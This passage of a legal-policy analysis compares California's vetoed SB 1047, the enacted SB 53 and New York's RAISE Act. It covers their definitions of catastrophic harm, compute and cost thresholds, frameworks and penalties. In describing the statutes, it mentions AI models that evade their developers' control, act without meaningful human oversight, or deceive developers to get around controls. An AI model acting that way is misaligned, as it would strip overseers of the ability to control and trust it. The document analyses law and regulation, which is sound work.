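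An earlier draft was much vaguer. According to Mowshowitz's *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, it also covered models that used less computing power but were likely to be about as capable as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. The legislature replaced that alternative with the cost requirement. The coalition later criticized the bill for relying on computing power and cost instead of capability, since a cheaper model might be just as dangerous. That is a reasonable objection to the bill's aim, but it conflicts with the complaint about vagueness, because a developer can measure computing power far more easily than it can predict what a model will be able to do.

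Anjney Midha, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, asked in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (2024) which costs counted toward the $100 million threshold, mentioning data, researchers' salaries, human feedback and earlier training runs. The bill settled most of this by counting only the cost of computing power, which excluded data purchases and salaries. It did not specify whether to include failed or experimental runs before the final one.

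### The price of cloud computing

In the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024), eight groups objected that the "average market price" of cloud computing would be "difficult to impossible" to determine. Cloud companies negotiate individual prices and give discounts for long contracts, so large customers may not pay the advertised price.

A hypothetical example shows how much this could matter. Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. Training a model with 10^26 operations then takes:

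10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours

Training a model with slightly more than 10^26 operations would cost about $139 million at $2 per chip-hour and about $90 million at $1.30. The model would be covered at the first price but not at the second, and the dividing line is about $1.44. If $2 were the advertised price and $1.30 the price under long contracts, the developer would have to decide how to average them.

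The cost also depends on the type of chip. A newer chip might cost $3 an hour but perform 10^15 useful operations per second, which would bring the cost of the same training down to about $83 million. The bill did not specify whether to use the price of the developer's own chips or a market average.

R Street overstated the problem when it wrote in its letter that this left developers "subject to regulatory whim." The bill let the developer make the first estimate and required only that it be reasonable, so a developer that documented its prices and method would have had a good defense even if the Attorney General preferred another figure. The bill also fixed the price at the start of training, so later market changes could not bring a model under the law. The uncertainty affected only models near the cost threshold. In the same example, a model trained with 10^27 operations would cost about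 $1.4 billion at the higher price and $900 million at the lower one, so it would be covered either way.

### Shifting thresholds and startups

Andreessen Horowitz argued that the thresholds were "arbitrary and shifting" and would soon cover many startups. In its August letter, the firm noted that several startups had already raised more than $100 million to train models. It also cited data from Epoch AI, a research group, showing that the computing power used to train AI models was growing about fourfold each year. Wiener had insisted that the bill did not apply to startups.

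Neither side described the text quite accurately. The bill had no exemption for startups, so it would have covered a young company that spent more than $100 million on computing power for one large model, but raising $100 million would not have been enough. The letter also cited three existing models above 3 × 10^25 operations as evidence that the law would soon cover more models. That threshold applied only to the computing power used to fine-tune a model that was already covered. The three models, which included Llama 3.1-405B and probably GPT-4, were new models, so the relevant threshold was 10^26 operations.

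Moore's Law, the long-running trend toward cheaper computing that the letter cites, also counts against its forecast. As computing gets cheaper, more companies can afford 10^26 operations, but those operations become less likely to cost $100 million. Mowshowitz expected the dollar thresholds to be the ones that mattered by 2027. Andreessen Horowitz's forecast would therefore come true only if many startups each spent more than $100 million, adjusted for inflation, on computing power for one model. A growing number of models above 10^26 operations would not be enough, since some of them might cost too little to be covered.

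Andreessen Horowitz had a better reason to worry about the state's power to change the thresholds. From 2027, the Government Operations Agency could set new computing thresholds every year. The firm claimed that the bill put "no requirements or guardrails" on this power when an earlier version gave it to the proposed Frontier Model Division. The Assembly privacy committee had already described the discretion as "considerably constrained." The thresholds had to reflect scientific literature and widely accepted standards, and the regulator had to consider similar federal thresholds and comments from industry and the public. Under the enrolled bill, the Board of Frontier Models also had to approve any change.

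These constraints still left plenty of room for judgment. The June text aimed the thresholds at models that posed the "greatest risk," while the enrolled bill required only "significant risk." The firmest limit was that the agency could not change the dollar amounts. At $2 per chip-hour, as in the example above, $100 million buys about 7.2 × 10^25 operations, so a new model trained with fewer operations would have stayed outside the law however low the agency set the computing threshold.

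### A gap for cheap fine-tuning

The August amendments added the $10 million minimum for fine-tuning to protect people who adapt open models. Calvin explained that anyone who spent less than that would have no duties as a developer. Mowshowitz read the bill as leaving the original developer responsible for these cheaper versions. That reading fits the supporters' section-by-section summary, which described a covered model derivative as any copy or modified version of a covered model.

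The enrolled text did not fit that description. It counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations *and* cost more than $10 million:

| Fine-tuning of a covered model | Status under the enrolled text |
|---|---|
| More than 3 × 10^25 operations, costing more than $10 million | New covered model |
| Less than 3 × 10^25 operations, costing more than $10 million | Covered model derivative |
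| $10 million or less, with no other changes | Neither, on a literal reading |

This was probably a drafting mistake. The June text had no minimum cost for derivatives, and a July summary by the law firm Foley (2024) treated copies with less than 3 × 10^25 operations of fine-tuning as derivatives. The legislature seems to have added the $10 million minimum to both definitions in August, although it was needed only in the definition of a covered model. The legal blog Inside Global Tech correctly reported that derivatives had to meet the dollar minimum, but wrongly described the computing limit as a minimum too.

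The gap mattered because cheap fine-tuning can change a model considerably. The Assembly privacy committee noted OpenAI's statement that its models' behavior begins to change after 50 to 100 training examples, which would cost far less than $10 million. Read literally, the bill's ban on releasing a dangerous derivative would not have applied to a copy fine-tuned that cheaply.

Other provisions would have closed much of the gap. The bill still required the original developer to test for the risks of later modifications, and it counted fine-tuning of any size as a modification. If a cheaply altered copy caused a disaster, the state could also have argued that the original covered model had "materially enabled" it. A copy combined with other software counted as a derivative regardless of what the fine-tuning cost, so building the altered model into an app could have brought it back under the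 law.

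## The veto and the new wording in SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Newsom did not cite vagueness as a reason for vetoing SB 1047. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected mainly to the bill's scope. He thought that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security," since smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to a large system's "most basic functions," whether or not the system handled sensitive data or critical decisions. He wanted a law based on evidence about how AI capabilities were developing.

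Newsom did not mention reasonable care, unreasonable risk or the definition of critical harm. The closest he came was saying that consequences for bad actors "must be clear and enforceable." His main objection was to basing the law on computing power and cost. He seemed to prefer a law based on a system's "actual risks," which would have been less clear because it would have been harder to apply in advance.

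After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for a policy framework. In June 2025, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. Wiener used its recommendations on transparency and incident reporting in a new bill, SB 53. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

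### SB 53's definition of "catastrophic risk"

SB 53 replaced critical harm with "catastrophic risk." Under the enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), this is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

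- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acts with no meaningful human oversight, in a way that is a cyberattack or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The list is closed and has no equivalent of SB 1047's "other grave harms." The definition excludes lawful activity of the federal government and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. It also excludes information that is publicly available "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data). A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

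This wording clarifies several points that SB 1047 left open. "More than 50" replaces the undefined "mass casualties." Because the dollar figure applies to every cause on the list, a biological weapon that destroyed crops but injured nobody could now qualify. The exclusion for public information also works better, because it does not cover a weapon plan that a model assembles from scattered papers if the plan is not available elsewhere in a similar form.

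SB 53 is also narrower in one respect. SB 1047 covered attacks on critical infrastructure by people who got precise instructions from a model. Under SB 53, a cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so a hacker who closely directs a model falls outside that part of the definition.

SB 53's coverage test is also simpler. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning by the developer. The law has no test based on training cost, so developers don't need to work out an average price for cloud computing. The heavier duties apply only to a "large frontier developer," one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. But SB 53 kept the broad definition of artificial intelligence that Andreessen Horowitz had attacked.

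### Why the legislature changed the definitions

Vagueness plays only a small part in the official explanations. *SB 53 (Wiener)*, a September 2025 analysis by staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, links the definition of catastrophic risk to the working group's advice to focus on "marginal risk," meaning danger beyond what earlier technologies such as search engines already posed. It also lists "narrowing and refining various definitions" among changes made "to address opposition concerns."

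Some of those concerns were about vagueness. The committee's July analysis, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), reprints a letter in which the California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups called the bill's definitions "vague and contradictory." The July draft used three overlapping terms: catastrophic risk, dangerous capability and critical safety incident. It covered models that could "assist in a cyberattack" and counted harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct." By September, the legislature had merged dangerous capability into catastrophic risk, removed assistance with cyberattacks and kept only "single incident."

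These changes closely match the letter, so the complaint probably had some effect. But they corrected SB 53's own drafts, and the committee's staff did not cite vagueness as the reason SB 53 left out SB 1047's duty of reasonable care. Staff did use the word "vague" for the July bill's penalty clause, which had left the amount blank.

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the coverage test every year, and to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them. The committee's staff wrote that this process should "provide clarity for developers regarding their obligations."

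### A published framework instead of a standard of care

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework." It must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including the capability thresholds it uses to identify catastrophic risk, its safeguards, its use of outside evaluators and its cybersecurity. The company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments before or when it releases a new model. The Assembly privacy committee noted that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these disclosures.

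The central legal question under SB 53 is therefore whether a developer followed its published framework. Under SB 1047, it would have been whether the developer was careful enough. Suppose a company's framework promises two weeks of testing whether a model can help with biological weapons, and the company tests for one week. That is a violation even if one week was reasonable. A company that had promised only one day of testing could comply by testing for one day.

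Developers get much clearer notice when they write the rule themselves, but the framework they write can still be vague. A promise to run a named test before every release is easy to check, whereas a promise to apply "appropriate mitigations" raises the same questions as "reasonable care," and the company has an incentive to choose the looser wording.

The July amendments to SB 53 would have addressed this problem. From 2030, an independent auditor would have had to report any part of a protocol that the company had not stated "clearly enough to determine whether the large developer has complied." The legislature removed the audit requirement before passing the bill. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement now depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

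Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the catastrophic risk standard as "a duty of care that regulators and courts can evaluate," which goes further than the statute does. The phrase "due care" appears only in the legislature's opening findings, which state that public safety will depend partly on it. No operative section requires a developer to keep catastrophic risk below a particular level, although ordinary negligence law still applies.

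The rule on false statements still includes a reasonableness test. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the rule exempts a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances." The exemption requires both, so an honest but careless statement could still break the law. The trade groups had asked in July for a narrower rule punishing only intentional or reckless falsehoods.

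The Attorney General can seek penalties only from large frontier developers, up to $1 million per violation depending on severity. The maximum for one violation is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold. SB 1047's penalties, which rose with the cost of training, could have been many times larger.

Outside accounts of the change also emphasize issues other than vagueness. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) identified liability as one of the most controversial parts of SB 1047 that the newer bills left out. Anthropic, which supported SB 53, contrasted the bill's disclosure rules with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before, which is nearly the opposite of objecting that SB 1047 was too vague.

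### New York's first version

New York's legislature passed the *Responsible AI safety and education act* (RAISE Act; New York State Senate, 2025) in June 2025, three months before SB 53 became law. The RAISE Act kept much more of SB 1047's language than SB 53 did.

The RAISE Act kept the term "critical harm" but defined it more precisely than SB 1047 did. The harm had to involve at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, and the developer's model had to have "caused or materially enabled" it. The definition covered only two causes, with no catch-all for others: a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a human did it.

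Under the act, a developer was also responsible for harm inflicted by another person only if the developer's activities were a "substantial factor" in the harm, the other person's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and better design or security could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. SB 1047 had covered most of this with the words "materially enabled."

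New York kept a $100 million cost threshold but removed two of the uncertainties in SB 1047's version. It used average published cloud prices, so privately negotiated discounts did not matter, and counted only the final training run.

New York's act defined critical harm more clearly than SB 1047 did but gave developers less guidance on how to avoid it. It required developers to "implement appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm" and barred them from deploying a model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm." The act did not define unreasonable risk, and it had no equivalent of the four factors that SB 1047 gave courts for judging reasonable care.

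The penalties made that gap more serious. The state could seek up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one, without showing any harm or imminent danger. The Reason Foundation's *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* objected that the bill gave the attorney general "extraordinary discretion" to decide what counted as an unreasonable risk. Strictly speaking, a court would have decided that, because the attorney general could sue but not write rules. But the text would have given the attorney general little guidance on whom to sue, which raises the concern about arbitrary enforcement.

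### New York's final version

Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the RAISE Act unless the legislature replaced its text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. She and Assemblymember Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor, then negotiated a compromise. Hochul signed the original act on December 19, 2025, on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and signed the amendment on March 27, 2026.

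The amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repealed the June text and replaced it with one that closely follows SB 53. It adopts California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word, and its exclusions and thresholds. It drops the ban on deploying a model that creates an unreasonable risk, and the terms "critical harm" and "appropriate safeguards." Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* presents the change as alignment between the two states and does not mention vagueness among its key points for developers.

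The two laws still differ in some ways. New York requires a framework to describe "in detail" how a company "handles" each subject, while California requires it to describe only how the company "approaches" each one. An earlier draft of SB 53 had required "specific detail," but the trade groups objected that this would help attackers and lock developers into particular methods. New York also gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and lets a state office write rules and consider additional reporting requirements. Those rules could clarify the statute, but they could also add to developers' obligations.

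The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027. New York opened a registration website for large frontier developers on November 10, 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026).

### The four texts compared

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (in force 2026) | RAISE as passed in June 2025 | RAISE from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
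| **Type of harm** | Critical harm from weapons, cyberattacks on infrastructure, or crimes by a model with limited oversight | Catastrophic risk from expert-level weapons help, unsupervised cyberattacks or listed crimes, or loss of control | Critical harm from weapons, or crimes by a model without meaningful human intervention | Same as SB 53 |
| **Numerical floor** | No number for mass casualties; $500 million for cyberattacks and crimes by a model | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion | Same as SB 53 |
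| **Catch-all** | "Other grave harms" of comparable severity | None | None | None |
| **Standard of conduct** | Take reasonable care; release no model that poses an unreasonable risk | Publish a framework and follow it | Use appropriate safeguards; deploy no model that creates an unreasonable risk | Publish a detailed framework and follow it |
| **Coverage test for new models** | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing cost | More than 10^26 operations; main duties also require revenue above $500 million | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing cost; lower cost threshold for some models trained from larger ones | Same as SB 53 |
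| **Maximum main penalty** | 10 percent of computing cost, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

### The words that are still uncertain

Neither law defines "foreseeable," "material" or "materially contribute," and all three terms require judgment. Suppose a developer estimates a 1 in 10,000 chance that its model will help someone kill more than 50 people. The text does not settle whether such a small chance of so large a loss is a "material" risk. It also does not specify whether "foreseeable" refers to what this developer expected or to what a competent developer should have expected.

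"Materially contribute" is vague in much the same way as SB 1047's "materially enabled," though it is probably easier to satisfy, because a model that only speeds up an attack has contributed to it. The June text of New York's RAISE Act had a fuller test for such cases, but the amendment removed it.

Other phrases create borderline cases. A person might approve each step of a model's cyberattack without understanding any of them, and it is unclear whether that would count as "meaningful" oversight. If thousands of copies of a model together steal more than $1 billion, a court would have to decide whether the thefts were a "single incident."

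These uncertainties matter less than they did under SB 1047 because the definition no longer determines whether a developer may release a model. A company that is unsure whether a risk is material can include it in its framework. The wording matters more for incident reports, where a mistake can lead to a penalty. Developers must report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, outside a test designed to produce that behavior, but only if the deception shows "materially increased catastrophic risk." In New York they may have to make that judgment within three days of determining that an incident has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe one has.

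### Objections from industry and the courts

In a July 2025 letter to California legislators, the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, said SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk was still "vague and overreaching" and lacked "clear and objective thresholds." The July draft already specified more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The group also objected to a $100 million computing-cost threshold that does not appear in the committee's July summary of the bill. Its objection to "evasion of human control" was stronger, because SB 53 gives no technical test for when a model has evaded control.

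By September, vagueness was a smaller part of the industry's case. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association acknowledged "meaningful improvements" but still opposed the bill unless the legislature amended it further. In the letter that the Assembly privacy committee reprinted, they objected to the revenue threshold, the risk to trade secrets, the 15-day reporting deadline and $1 million fines for possible paperwork errors. They also wanted 60 days to correct violations.

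Two of the groups' remaining complaints were about clarity. They said SB 53 did not make clear whether the original developer remained responsible after an unrelated company had substantially modified its model. They also objected to the wording that protects whistleblowers who reasonably believe they are reporting a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The groups called these terms "inherently subjective." But the phrase limits which reports the law protects, so removing it without a replacement would have broadened the protection.

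Policy researchers in 2026 focused more on whether published frameworks were the right approach. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* sees an emerging consensus around safety frameworks, citing laws and bills in California, New York, Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts. SB 53 nevertheless became "a top target in Washington," according to The New Republic's *Risk Assessment*.

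It is unclear whether anyone has challenged either law in court for vagueness. A challenger would have a harder case than against SB 1047, because both laws impose civil penalties on large businesses and neither requires a company to guess how much risk is acceptable. Both laws also require companies to publish their views on catastrophic risk and penalize them for misleading statements, which could raise a different constitutional problem. A company could argue for the stricter vagueness test that applies to speech, though the exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith would help the state defend the rule.
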